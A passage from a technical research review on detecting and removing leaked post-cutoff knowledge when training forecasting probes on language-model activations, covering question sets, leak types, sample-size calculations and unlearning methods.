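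1. Train the probe on exposed questions that resolved at least six months before the cutoff. If the training questions run right up to it, the probe's practice with current topics ends on the same date as the model's memory, and either could cause a jump.
2. Freeze the probe and score it on other questions that resolved within 90 days of the cutoff, on both sides.
3. Train a text-only classifier on the same training questions and score it on the same test questions. It should use word counts, because embeddings from another language model may contain memories of their own.
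4. For each test question, subtract the probe's squared error from the classifier's. This gives the probe's advantage over the text. Compare its average before and after the cutoff.
5. Repeat the comparison at false cutoffs several months away, and resample whole events rather than single questions when calculating confidence intervals.

The subtraction in step 4 removes changes that affect the probe and the classifier equally, such as a run of easy questions. The classifier has no recency effect, so it would be a poor control over several years. This matters less near the cutoff, because the recency effect should change little within a few weeks.

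Splitting the questions by date should show a gap like the one in the two-signal example, where the probe trained on exposed questions has a Brier score of 0.119 before the cutoff and 0.269 after it. About 0.11 of that 0.150 difference comes from memory improving the probe's score on exposed questions, and the other 0.04 comes from memories that mislead it on clean questions.

A researcher can learn more by running the same comparison on a probe trained only on clean questions, leaving out the questions it trained on. In the example, this probe scores 0.228 on both sides of the split because it gives the memory signal no weight. A real probe trained this way might still show a jump, which would suggest that remembered outcomes share a direction with ordinary beliefs.

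For difference-in-differences, the researcher gives the same prompts to the target model and to a control model with an earlier cutoff, and trains one probe on each model's activations. Both probes use the same questions, labels and test set, but the layer must be chosen separately for each. The researcher then subtracts the control probe's change in Brier score from the target probe's. This method assumes that, without leakage, both probes' scores would change by the same amount. Parallel scores in the models' own answers would not be enough to support this assumption, because two models can gain the same knowledge of recent events and still encode it differently. The researcher should instead check the probes on questions whose outcomes neither model could have seen in training.

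Suitable pairs exist among small models. ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, which Arunkumar and colleagues describe, are families of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and a separate version for each yearly cutoff. The 2022 version could be the target and the 2019 version the control, with questions from 2020 to 2024. The two share a design and differ mainly in their training text. But the control's knowledge would go stale between 2020 and 2022 while the target's stayed fresh, so the recency effect might not cancel out.

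Statistical power could be a bigger problem. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether model versions with fixed cutoffs did better on outcomes that could have been in their training data than on later ones. The differences in AUROC ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and all five confidence intervals included zero. The study had only 100 quarters of growth data, and a probe study would need far more questions than that on each side of the cutoff.

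Correctness probes need an extra step in both methods because leakage also changes their labels. On yes/no questions, the researcher can convert the probe's output into a probability of yes and score it against the actual outcome, which is the same for every model.

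## Building question sets that resolve after the cutoff

Testing a probe on clean questions requires enough of them. Researchers can take questions that forecasting platforms published before anyone knew the answer, or have a language model write questions afterwards from dated news articles.

### Questions from live platforms

Zhang and Stadie took their questions from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that contains only questions about future events whose answers are unknown when a forecaster submits a prediction. Slides from ForecastBench (2025) describe a new round of 1,000 questions every two weeks. Of these, 250 come from four forecasting platforms (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative), 250 come from databases of share prices, temperatures, armed conflicts and the like, and 500 combine pairs of such questions. *The copier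 line* describes rounds without the combined questions, in which each platform question comes with its market price from ten days before forecasts are due.

Epoch AI writes that ForecastBench carries no risk of training contamination, because nobody knows the outcomes yet. This is true of forecasts made at the time, but a model trained a year later may have read the outcomes. It makes no difference when a researcher runs a downloadable model released before the event, because its weights are fixed. So a researcher can train a probe on such a model using past ForecastBench rounds, without having taken part in them.

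The database questions are repetitive, which makes them less useful for probing. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 come from one database of armed conflicts and follow two sentence templates. A probe could do well on these by learning how often each template resolves to yes.

Platform questions are more varied, but people may have been forecasting them in public for years. Manifold users began betting in May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model trained on text from 2024 may have learned those forecasts, so its probe could partly reflect them even though the question resolves after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues propose measuring how much a forecaster improves on the crowd, which is possible here because each question comes with a market price.

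### Questions from dated news

Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probe uses OpenForesight, a question set that Chandak and colleagues built from articles published by five news outlets between June 2023 and April 2025. DeepSeek-v3 generated three questions per article, and Llama-4-Maverick checked and edited them.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write three questions per article | 744,963 |
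| Keep questions that look forward and have one clear answer in the article | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Remove leaked answers | 150,500 |
| Filter by type of answer, dropping numbers | 62,279 |
| Keep questions that resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

More than 40% of the questions that reached the leak-removal step contained the answer word for word, although the instructions had forbidden it. In this step, the model is prompted to identify the answer, look for it in the background and resolution criteria, and rewrite only the words that give it away, leaving the question's title unchanged. For example, if the background of the Ukrainian question mentioned a vote on Svyrydenko's appointment, the model would change this to a vote on a new prime minister. This step fixed about 90% of the cases. An exact text search then discarded questions that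 still contained the answer, but such a search cannot catch a description such as "the current economy minister".

Qwen3-8B became a worse forecaster after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions, but a better one after training on 30,000 questions from which leaked answers had been removed. These results come from model outputs, but a probe that reads the same prompts could also learn to rely on leaked answers.

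Chandak and colleagues built the test set more carefully. A stronger model wrote 1,000 questions from five other outlets, and a model with web search dropped the questions it could not answer and looked up when each outcome first became known. After a manual review, 302 questions remained: 94 resolved in May 2025, 85 in June, 76 in July and 47 in August.

Most answers in OpenForesight are names of people or places, which suits a correctness probe. To train an outcome probe, the researcher must turn each question into a yes/no question by proposing an answer, and half of these answers should be wrong but plausible. If the wrong answers are obviously wrong, the probe can learn to spot them without forecasting.

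### Leaks that a correct date does not prevent

A question can resolve well after the model's release and still give away its answer. Paleka and colleagues describe three ways this happens.

**Choosing questions with hindsight.** One set of questions generated from news asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, and the sensible forecast would have been no. The answer is yes because the question was written only after the news reported the discovery. Paleka and colleagues estimate, by their own judgement, that over 90% of the questions in that set are this specific.

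The effect was measured with a small text classifier based on a 2021 language model, whose training data could not have included any of the outcomes. The classifier was given no news. On yes/no questions from the set, balanced so that guessing would score 50%, it was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold.

A partial remedy is to pair each question with a near-copy that resolves the other way, for example by changing the street. The questions remain oddly specific, but their specificity no longer predicts a yes. Open-ended questions avoid this bias toward yes, but they can still reveal that something happened. From a question about who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July, a forecaster can infer that a confirmation is coming. A text-only baseline trained on the same questions shows how much of a probe's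 score could come from such clues.

**Questions whose presence implies the answer.** Another set contained only questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Nobody could have established a "no" until 2036, so its inclusion in the set meant the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the set had resolved early in this way.

If a question asks whether something will happen by December and has already resolved in April, the answer is usually yes. A language model can exploit this pattern only if it knows when the test takes place, but a probe can learn it from the labels, because every training question with a distant deadline resolved to yes. The remedy is to select questions by deadline, keeping only those for which every possible answer could be verified by the day of collection. Anyone who uses the resolved part of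 a ForecastBench round faces the same problem.

Date-restricted search results can leak information about later events even if every page is correctly dated, because the search engine's ranking can reflect what people found important later. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

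A fixed archive, such as the monthly snapshots of news sites that Chandak and colleagues used, solves the problem of wrongly dated pages. Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping later knowledge out of the ranking by using simple keyword matching or an embedding model from before the as-of date, though either may find articles that are less relevant. A probe can also run on the question alone, which removes search leakage completely. This would probably reduce accuracy, since retrieved news improved the accuracy of the models Chandak and colleagues tested by 9–18%.

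### An audit of search results

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* measures the leakage that remains when a researcher takes most of these precautions. The paper tested a system that searches the web before forecasting, on questions from two ForecastBench rounds dated 26 October and 9 November 2025. It used two Gemini models with a stated cutoff of January 2025 and GPT-5.4 with a stated cutoff of August 2025. The paper treats these cutoffs as a criterion for selecting models, not as proof that post-training added no later information.

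The system restricted searches by date, and a language model then read every result and filtered out those that mentioned later events. The system also cut off its data sources at the forecast date and blocked web pages that might show the answer. A different language model later reviewed 2,272 search results from the October round and classified 341 as leaks. The filter had caught 320 of these, and the other 21 made up 1.5% of the results that reached the forecaster. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, gives a similar figure of 1.65% of search results for *AIA Forecaster* (2025), another system that searches the web.

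The rate per question is much higher because the system read about 18 results for each question. At least one flagged result reached the forecaster on 14 of the 76 questions that used web search, or 18%. Reporting only the share of leaked results therefore understates how many forecasts could be affected.

The count of 14 is uncertain because no person checked the verdicts. The reviewing model once flagged a page about Ethiopia only because the title of a link on it contained a later date. Any leaks that both models missed would raise the count. The audit also doesn't measure whether the flagged results changed any forecasts.

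The paper also reports a search of the models' reasoning for facts from after the forecast date, but it warns that finding none cannot rule out leakage from the weights. Suppose a model trained on text up to the end of 2025 has to forecast, as of June 2025, whether Svyrydenko will become prime minister. It could write that she is a senior minister with the president's support and give her a 90% chance. Both facts were already true in June, and the model's memory of her appointment would affect only the probability.

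### How many clean questions a test needs

If a probe gets 65% of 302 questions right, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 302) = 0.027. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times this, or about ±5.4 percentage points. For the 47 August questions alone, it would be ±14 points. Live tests are often small too. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a live test of the AIA Forecaster on 64 markets, which its developers considered too few to distinguish the forecaster from the market consensus.

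Comparing exposed and clean questions takes far more, because both scores are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

If accuracy is 70% on exposed questions and 65% on clean ones, n is 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,372, or about 1,400 questions in each set. With 302 in each, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect is about 10 points. About 70 questions in each set would be enough to detect the drop from 83% to 62% in the earlier two-signal example. A small clean set can thus reveal heavy leakage, but it can't rule out moderate leakage. Even a significant gap could partly reflect the recency effect.

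**Correlated questions.** These calculations assume that every question provides independent information. If questions come in groups of m and the probe's errors within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number of questions is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If questions come in groups of three with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, 302 questions give about as much information as 189 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from ±5.4 to ±6.8 points. The number of questions needed per set rises from 1,400 to 2,240.

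Some groups of questions are much more closely related. Each ForecastBench round that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* used included 20 questions about temperatures at French weather stations, and temperatures at these stations have an average correlation of 0.93. The probe's errors may be less correlated than the temperatures, but even at a correlation of 0.5, 20 such questions provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

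A single event can also affect questions that seem unrelated. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting 2025 politics from September 2024, when nobody knew who would win the US presidential election. A forecaster who assumes one winner does very well if that guess is right. If a researcher tries probes on 30 layers and keeps the best, that probe may have scored highest because it happened to favor the winning candidate. Testing on several periods with different as-of dates makes a probe less likely to score well through this kind of luck.

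**Different base rates.** In the two ForecastBench rounds, 12% of the platform questions resolved to yes, compared with 35% of the outcomes in the database questions. A forecaster who always predicts the base rate for each type gets a Brier score of 0.106 on the platform questions and 0.228 on the database questions. If 70% of the exposed questions but only 30% of the clean ones come from databases, they score 0.191 on the exposed set and 0.142 on the clean set. This advantage of 0.049 on the clean set could hide a real leak.

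A probe can also look skilled because base rates differ between question types. If a set has equal numbers of platform and database questions, a probe that only tells the two types apart has an AUROC of 0.66. The exposed and clean sets should therefore have the same mix of sources, question types and forecast horizons, and the researcher should also calculate the AUROC separately for each type.

### Why clean sets expire

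If a successor to Qwen3-8B is trained on text up to December 2025, its training data may include the outcomes of the OpenForesight test questions, and even the questions themselves, because Chandak and colleagues published their data. They note that any fixed forecasting dataset loses value as newer models appear, and they released their method so that others can generate new questions. Their test set cost about $800 to create. At the same cost per question, 1,400 questions would cost about $3,700, not counting the time for manual review.

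Waiting for platform questions to resolve is slower. In each of the two ForecastBench rounds, about 100 of the 250 platform questions had resolved after five months. At that rate, collecting 1,400 resolved questions takes 14 rounds, or about half a year, and then five months of waiting. By then the developer may have released a new model. Paleka and colleagues find that training cutoffs are moving closer to release dates, which shortens the period available for backtesting.

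Most questions that resolve in time have short horizons. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, resolved ForecastBench questions are skewed toward the shortest horizons and toward database questions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in pointing out the benchmark's limits, but the two rounds fit this description. Their database questions have horizons of up to ten years, and only those of 7, 30 and 90 days had resolved. Good results on a new clean set are therefore little evidence of how well a probe forecasts a year ahead.

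Expiry affects new models only, so Qwen3-8B and the OpenForesight test set remain usable together for studying leakage.

### Pairing models with question sets

The earlier two-date rule also works for choosing a question set. Clean questions resolved after the model's release, and exposed questions resolved before the earliest credible estimate of the model's cutoff. The researcher leaves out the rest.

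| Question set | Llama-3.3-70B, released December 2024 | Qwen3-8B, released April 2025 | Successor trained on text to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight training questions, January 2024 to January 2025 | Leave out | Leave out | Exposed |
| OpenForesight training questions, February to April 2025 | Clean | Leave out | Exposed |
| OpenForesight test questions, May to August 2025 | Clean | Clean | Exposed |
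| ForecastBench rounds from late 2025, resolved by April 2026 | Clean | Clean | Depends on the resolution and release dates |

Using an older model can solve the problem of sample size. If the OpenForesight training questions are spread evenly over time, nearly 10,000 of them resolved between February and April 2025. All of these are clean for Llama-3.3-70B, so there are enough to train a probe on clean questions and still have 1,400 for testing. But the model's knowledge was already more than a year old by then, so its forecasts may be worse than a newer model's for reasons unrelated to the probe.

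It is best to decide first how many clean questions the study needs for training, validation and testing, and then choose the newest open-weight model with at least that many resolving after its cutoff.

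## Removing later knowledge from the model

There are far more exposed questions than clean ones, and researchers could use them if they could remove what the model learned after the as-of date. Researchers have tried to do this in the prompt, the output probabilities, the training data and the activations. Most of them wanted to change what the model writes, which isn't enough for a probe because the outcome has to be absent from the vector h.

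| Method | What it changes | Activations that a probe reads |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore later events | The prompt | Usually change, but the outcome may still be readable |
| Correcting the output probabilities | The last step before the model picks a token | Stay the same for the same text |
| Training only on text up to a date | The weights, from the start | Contain no outcome if the date filter works |
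| Editing the activations | The residual stream at a chosen layer | Change, but the outcome may still be readable |

None of the papers discussed below trained a forecasting probe. Their results come from model outputs, so any conclusions about probes are inferences.

### Telling the model to forget

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models about 470 yes/no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 had resolved before April 2024, the earliest of the models' cutoffs, and the rest after January 2025, the latest cutoff. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should do equally well on both groups.

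The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between the groups. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress.

Asking the models to reason step by step changed little once the instruction was in place. An automated audit found later facts in the reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases, yet the gap was still 0.067 for ordinary models and 0.097 for models trained specifically to reason. In one example, a Gemini model put the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 at 4%. Its reasoning cited only historical base rates, which it had put at 10–20%. The lower forecast could come from memory or from an ordinary adjustment to those rates.

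The two groups are not a fair comparison, though, because a forecaster who knew nothing after January 2023 would be predicting at most 16 months ahead in the earlier group and at least two years ahead in the later one. Some gap should therefore remain even if the instruction worked perfectly. Human forecasters did almost equally well on both groups (0.232 and 0.243), but Li and colleagues used forecasts from the first two weeks after each question opened, so the humans did not face this difference.

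Comparing models on the same questions avoids the problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a September cutoff, scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek did slightly worse on clean questions (0.23 against 0.21), so it probably used later knowledge despite the instruction, although some of that knowledge may have been evidence rather than outcomes.

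Prompting a model to forget something works better when the question is directly about it. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three kinds of knowledge on DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o.

| What the model should forget | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Who is US president, as of 2022 | 82.5% |
| A newer meaning of a word | "TikTok", as of about 2010 | 70.0% |
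| An event that changed the answer | The year of the Tokyo Olympics, as of 2018 | 19.2% |

The right answer to the Olympics question is 2020, because a model without knowledge of the pandemic should go by the original schedule. Later knowledge that helps answer a forecasting question is likewise often about something other than the event being forecast.

Reasoning models did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues found larger gaps for reasoning models, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two tests measure different things. A model can choose 2020 once it works out that the question calls for the scheduled year. A Brier score registers small shifts in probability toward the truth that a choice between two answers misses.

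In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish storing a later fact from using it. For questions about single events, they first check that a model can state the fact when no cutoff is imposed, then test whether the fact appears in its answer when one is. Leakage persisted in GPT, Gemini and Claude models across five prompting strategies, including one in which the model checked its own answer. Liu and colleagues don't count a stored fact as a failure if the answer doesn't use it, but a probe could still use it.

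### Why the outcome can stay readable

In the models that researchers usually probe, the vector at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the instruction comes after the question, it therefore has no effect on the vectors for the question's tokens.

An instruction to ignore later knowledge changes the activations the probe reads if it comes before the question, or if the probe reads the last token of the prompt. But the model can still encode the outcome without giving it as the answer. For example, it might retrieve the outcome in its middle layers and switch to a different answer only in the last few.

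Weakening the memory may not be enough either. In the earlier two-signal example, the probe gave the honest signal a weight of 0.62 and the memory signal a weight of 2.94. If the instruction halves the memory signal, its contribution falls to 1.47, which still outweighs the honest signal whenever they disagree, so accuracy on exposed questions stays at 83%. The memory signal would have to shrink to about a fifth of its original size before the honest signal outweighed it. A probe trained with the instruction in place could also offset the halving by doubling the memory signal's weight.

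To check for this, a researcher can train a probe with the instruction in the prompt and repeat the earlier test on coin-flip events. If the probe scores reliably above chance on held-out events, the outcomes are still in the activations.

### Correcting the output probabilities

In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) leave the large model unchanged and correct its output with two small models, a method they call divergence decoding.

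1. Fine-tune one copy of a small model on text to forget, such as news from after 2010, and another copy on text to keep.
2. Give the same text to all three models. Each returns a logit for every possible next token, a score that a standard formula (the softmax) converts into a probability.
3. Adjust the large model's logits:

   corrected = large + α × (keep − forget).

4. Convert the corrected logits into probabilities, pick the next token, and repeat.

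The correction multiplies the large model's odds of one token against another by the ratio of the small keep model's odds to the small forget model's odds, raised to the power α. Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only options, and the large model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9, the forget model 0.8 and the keep model 0.5. The odds of "Yes" are then 9, 4 and 1. With α = 1, the corrected odds are 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, a probability of 0.69. With α = 2, they are 9 × (1/4)² = 0.56, a probability of 0.36. On a standard unlearning benchmark, Merchant and Levy chose the α that came closest to a model retrained without the unwanted text, but a researcher who had such a model would not need the correction.

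They also tested the method on company mergers, with Gemma 3 27B as the large model and two copies of Gemma 3 4B as the small ones. From 294 large deals, they kept 41 that the 27B model usually recalled and the 4B model usually did not. They set the date in the prompt to the end of the year before the deal and asked which companies the buyer might acquire. The correction significantly reduced how often the model named the real target. General ability changed little, with the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, falling from 77.9 to 77.6. A variant that bans the tokens on which the small models differ most lowered the score to 75.1.

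The 41 deals suit the method, because fine-tuning changes a small model less if it already knows a deal. The forget model also trained on questions and answers about the deals it was supposed to remove. The test therefore doesn't show that a small model trained on general later news would remove knowledge of a particular outcome. In a second test, on airline stocks, the forget model learned about 2014 to 2016 and the keep model about 2022 to 2024, so the correction removed old knowledge rather than later knowledge.

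The correction may improve the generated text, but it cannot help a probe that reads the prompt. For a text x, the large model computes its activations h = f(x) using weights that the method does not change. The model then turns the last layer's vector into logits, and the correction is applied only after that step. The activations h and the probe's output σ(w·h + b) are therefore the same with or without the correction.

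Once the model starts writing, the correction may change which token it generates, and later activations then reflect different text. This would affect a probe that averages activations over a chain of reasoning, but every activation still comes from weights that store the outcome.

The correction also changes the labels for a correctness probe, because the model gives fewer remembered answers and is right less often on exposed questions. However, the activations at the end of the prompt are still those of a model that has learned the outcome.

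One could instead apply the same subtraction to probes by training an outcome probe on each of the three models and combining their log-odds. This is untested, and the researcher would again have to guess α.

### Training only on text up to a date

Of these methods, only training from scratch on dated text keeps the outcome out of the weights altogether. How well it works depends on how accurately the documents are dated.

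Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. They filtered web pages by the date on which a crawler saved them. A page can be saved after it was written but not before, so this filter may exclude some older pages but won't admit pages written after the cutoff.

Teaching the models to follow instructions was harder, because a current model wrote the practice questions and answers. A script discarded any pair that contained words from outside the source document, apart from function words such as pronouns and conjunctions. Yan and colleagues conclude that the remaining pairs contain no later information. But a pair can express later information using only words from the document. If an article from before an election names both candidates and contains the word "won", a model trained on later text could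 write the result, and the script would keep the pair.

The check for later knowledge covers only the base models, before any instruction tuning. It measured how unlikely company headlines from each quarter were under the models, and this measure began to rise around the cutoff year, as it should. A probe is therefore safer on the base models than on the instruction-tuned ones.

For *NoLBERT*, Kakhbod and Li (2025) trained a model with 109 million parameters on text from 1976 to 1995 and built its tokenizer from scratch to keep out later vocabulary. They tested it on 20 words whose meanings have changed, such as "token", which now also refers to a crypto asset. When the word was removed from a sentence, the model gave it about 16 times more probability on average if the sentence used the old meaning than if it used the new one. This shows that older usage dominates, but a test of 20 words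 cannot rule out that some later documents were in the training data.

Documents written after 1913 slipped into the training data of TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained it mostly on digitized library books, after removing library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. The model still produced answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals and other serials that the library had catalogued under the year the series began. Unlike a crawl date, that year can be decades earlier than the text itself.

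Asked about 1,168 events from after the cutoff, the model showed knowledge of 0.3% to 0.6% of them, depending on the version, and also gave the correct year for at most 0.1%. These low rates are only partly reassuring, because the model showed knowledge of at most 20.5% of the events from before the cutoff, and also gave the correct year for at most 6.2%. Since it recalls so little of what it should know, it could contain many more leaks than its answers reveal, and a probe might find some of them.

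All three models are weak by current standards. The 2024 version of DatedGPT scores 23.7% on MMLU, where guessing among four answers gives 25%. On a set of easy science questions, TypewriterLM scores 43.3% and Qwen3-4B scores 77.4%. Modern wording may explain part of that gap. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Even so, a probe on one of these models may show no forecasting skill because the model has little.

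### Comparing models with and without later knowledge

Date-limited models are probably more useful as controls than as forecasters. Yan and colleagues used theirs to measure lookahead bias on 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024. As in the earlier stock test, the models labelled headlines from −1 (bad) to +1 (good). In the version without later knowledge, the previous year's model labelled each year's headlines. In the version with it, the 2024 model labelled them all.

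For the instruction-tuned models, a label one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher without later knowledge, and 0.330 points higher with it. To test the difference, Yan and colleagues estimated

return = β₁ × s_f + β₂ × (s_b − s_f) + error,

with controls for company and date, where s_f is the label without later knowledge and s_b the label with it. The second term was worth 0.264 points per standard deviation (t = 10.65), which they call the lookahead premium.

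This premium probably overstates the leakage. The right-hand side can be rearranged as (β₁ − β₂) × s_f + β₂ × s_b, so β₂ is positive whenever the second label adds information to the first, as it usually does. Suppose that both labels equal the headline's true tone plus independent errors with the same variance as the tone. The regression then gives a premium two thirds as large as the effect of a single label on its own, even though neither label contains any leakage.

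The rise from 0.283 to 0.330 does not have this problem, but Yan and colleagues report no significance test for it. The 2024 model may also process headlines better, since it averages 41.8 on general benchmarks, compared with 39.4 for the 2013 model.

The same approach would suit a probe. Every question should be asked as of the end of the earlier model's training text and resolve before the later model's cutoff. With DatedGPT, one could compare the 2019 and 2021 versions on questions asked as of the end of 2019 that resolved during 2020. The earlier model then has no information that an honest forecaster would lack, and any outcomes or evidence that the later model adds are leakage.

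The researcher trains a separate outcome probe on each model, because models trained separately from scratch do not share directions in their activations. Both probes use the same questions, labels and held-out test set. The gap between their test scores estimates how much the leak inflates a probe's score. Unlike difference-in-differences, this method requires no questions from after the later model's cutoff.

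The two models also differ in ways unrelated to the leak, such as their random starting weights. To measure the effect of the starting weights, the researcher could train a second copy of the 2019 model from a different random start and compare probes on the two copies. Training the copy would take about 2,000 hours on A100 GPUs. The estimate of the leak would also apply only to models of this size, since larger models memorize more.

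### Removing the memory from the activations

Editing the activations would let a researcher keep a capable model. Existing methods target text that a model can recite word for word, and most are designed to stop the model from reciting it rather than to hide the content from a probe.

Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, add a fixed vector v to the activations at one layer to suppress a Gemma model's recall of the opening lines of famous novels. They report that this works with little loss of general ability. It would not hinder a linear probe on the edited layer, because adding v to every activation h changes the probe's output, w·h + b, by the same amount, w·v, for every question. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, and a retrained probe absorbs the shift into b.

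Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, edit the activations only at some tokens. They compare the model with a reference model that has seen the text less often, and find the positions where the extra exposure raised the probability of the next token. From these they calculate a direction u that detects such positions and a direction v that makes the memorized token less likely. When the size of u·h exceeds a threshold, the method replaces h with

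h′ = h − β(u·h)v,

where β sets the strength. In Pythia-6.9B this reduced verbatim recall from 89% to 7%, but perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose by 50%.

The edit need not remove anything a probe could use. Multiplying both sides by u gives

u·h′ = (1 − β u·v)(u·h).

Unless β u·v equals 1, the signal along u remains at a different size, and a retrained probe can adjust its weight to compensate. An event's outcome also differs from a recited passage because the model learned it from many differently worded articles. Zhang and colleagues note that a position their method detects may reflect legitimate learning.

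To hide the memory from a linear probe, the edit has to delete a direction completely. If m is a vector of length 1 that points along the memory, then

h′ = h − (m·h)m

has no component along m. Finding m is difficult because on most exposed questions the remembered outcome is also the actual outcome. A probe trained to find the memory would have the same labels as an outcome probe and would learn a mixture of memory and judgement. Close elections and other coin-flip events from before the cutoff would be better training questions, since judgement contributes almost nothing there.

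Even if m is estimated perfectly, deleting it also removes most of the belief signal when the memory and belief directions nearly coincide. If c is the cosine of the angle between them, the fraction of the belief signal that remains is √(1 − c²), which is 87% for c = 0.5, 44% for c = 0.9 and zero for c = 1. Slocum and colleagues found that probes often could not distinguish planted claims from real knowledge, which suggests that the overlap could be large, though those were not forecasting probes.

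Deletion can reduce a model's accuracy even on tasks other than forecasting. In one of the small arithmetic models that Zhang and colleagues tested, LEACE, an existing method for erasing a concept from activations, ended verbatim recall but lowered accuracy from 97% to 74%.

After deleting later knowledge from the model, a researcher should retrain the forecasting probe and test it on two sets of questions. The probe should do no better than chance on held-out coin-flip events from before the cutoff, and as well as it did before the deletion on clean questions. If both scores fall, memory and belief probably overlap, and the deletion has removed some of the forecasting skill the probe was supposed to measure.

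## A published forecasting probe and tests in other domains

Most of the evidence so far comes from models' written output. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on a model's forecasts of real news events, so their study can show how much leakage might affect a working forecasting probe. Their own question was whether a model's activations give better-calibrated confidence than its stated probability.

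### How the probes work

The main model is Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which Eternis made by training Qwen3-8B further on forecasting questions. It receives an open-ended OpenForesight question, usually with passages from five news articles. It then reasons in writing and gives a short answer and a probability. A second language model judges whether the answer is right, and the correctness probe is trained to predict that verdict.

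Each probe pools the activations of all tokens up to a chosen point in the text into a single vector. Let X be the matrix of activations at one layer, with one row for each of the N tokens.

- **Mean pooling** averages the rows.
- **Attention pooling** takes a weighted average, with weights softmax(Xq). The probe learns the vector q, and tokens whose activations align with q count for more.
- **Covariance pooling** computes (1/N)(XL)ᵀ(XR), where L and R each hold 64 learned directions. The result is a 64 × 64 table of averaged products, which shows how pairs of directions vary together.

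A linear step then turns the pooled numbers into a probability, but a covariance probe is not linear in the activations, because its inputs are products of them. It may therefore detect information that a linear probe would miss, and it is harder to argue that it is too weak to learn the task itself.

Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe for every combination of the three pooling methods, 36 layers and seven stopping points between the start and end of the reasoning, 756 in total. They tested the probes on 3,020 runs, in which the model answered each of 302 questions ten times.

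### Better calibration, the same ranking

Attention probes separated right from wrong answers well but were overconfident. Covariance probes separated them equally well and were much better calibrated, so Sarfati and colleagues chose a covariance probe at layer 21 that reads most of the reasoning. They also trained probes on two models from Zhipu AI (Z.ai), GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, without changing the models.

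| Model | Probe | AUROC: probe | AUROC: stated probability | ECE: probe | ECE: stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Covariance, layer 21 | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Mean, layer 28 | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Attention, layer 18 | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe ranks answers no better than the model's own stated probability does, but it is better calibrated. The model's answers are right 70% of the time when its stated probability is about 93%, and 44% of the time when it is about 75%. The probe's probabilities stay close to the observed frequencies throughout.

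A rescaling of the stated probabilities, fitted on separate questions, might have been a simpler way to correct their overconfidence without changing their order. Sarfati and colleagues don't report this comparison for the forecaster, but they do for an experiment on mathematics, where one model's rescaled probabilities had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

The forecaster's score may also be slightly too high, because layer 21 was picked out by comparing layers and pooling methods on the test questions. With 302 questions, an AUROC of this size has a standard error of about 0.03, so the best of 756 probes could lead partly by luck. For the two GLM models, Sarfati and colleagues chose the layer and pooling method on validation questions instead.

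### What the probe can read before any reasoning

Probes that stop at the end of the prompt already reach an AUROC of about 0.76. The ten runs of a question share the same activations at that point, so they get the same score. The probe can only separate questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong.

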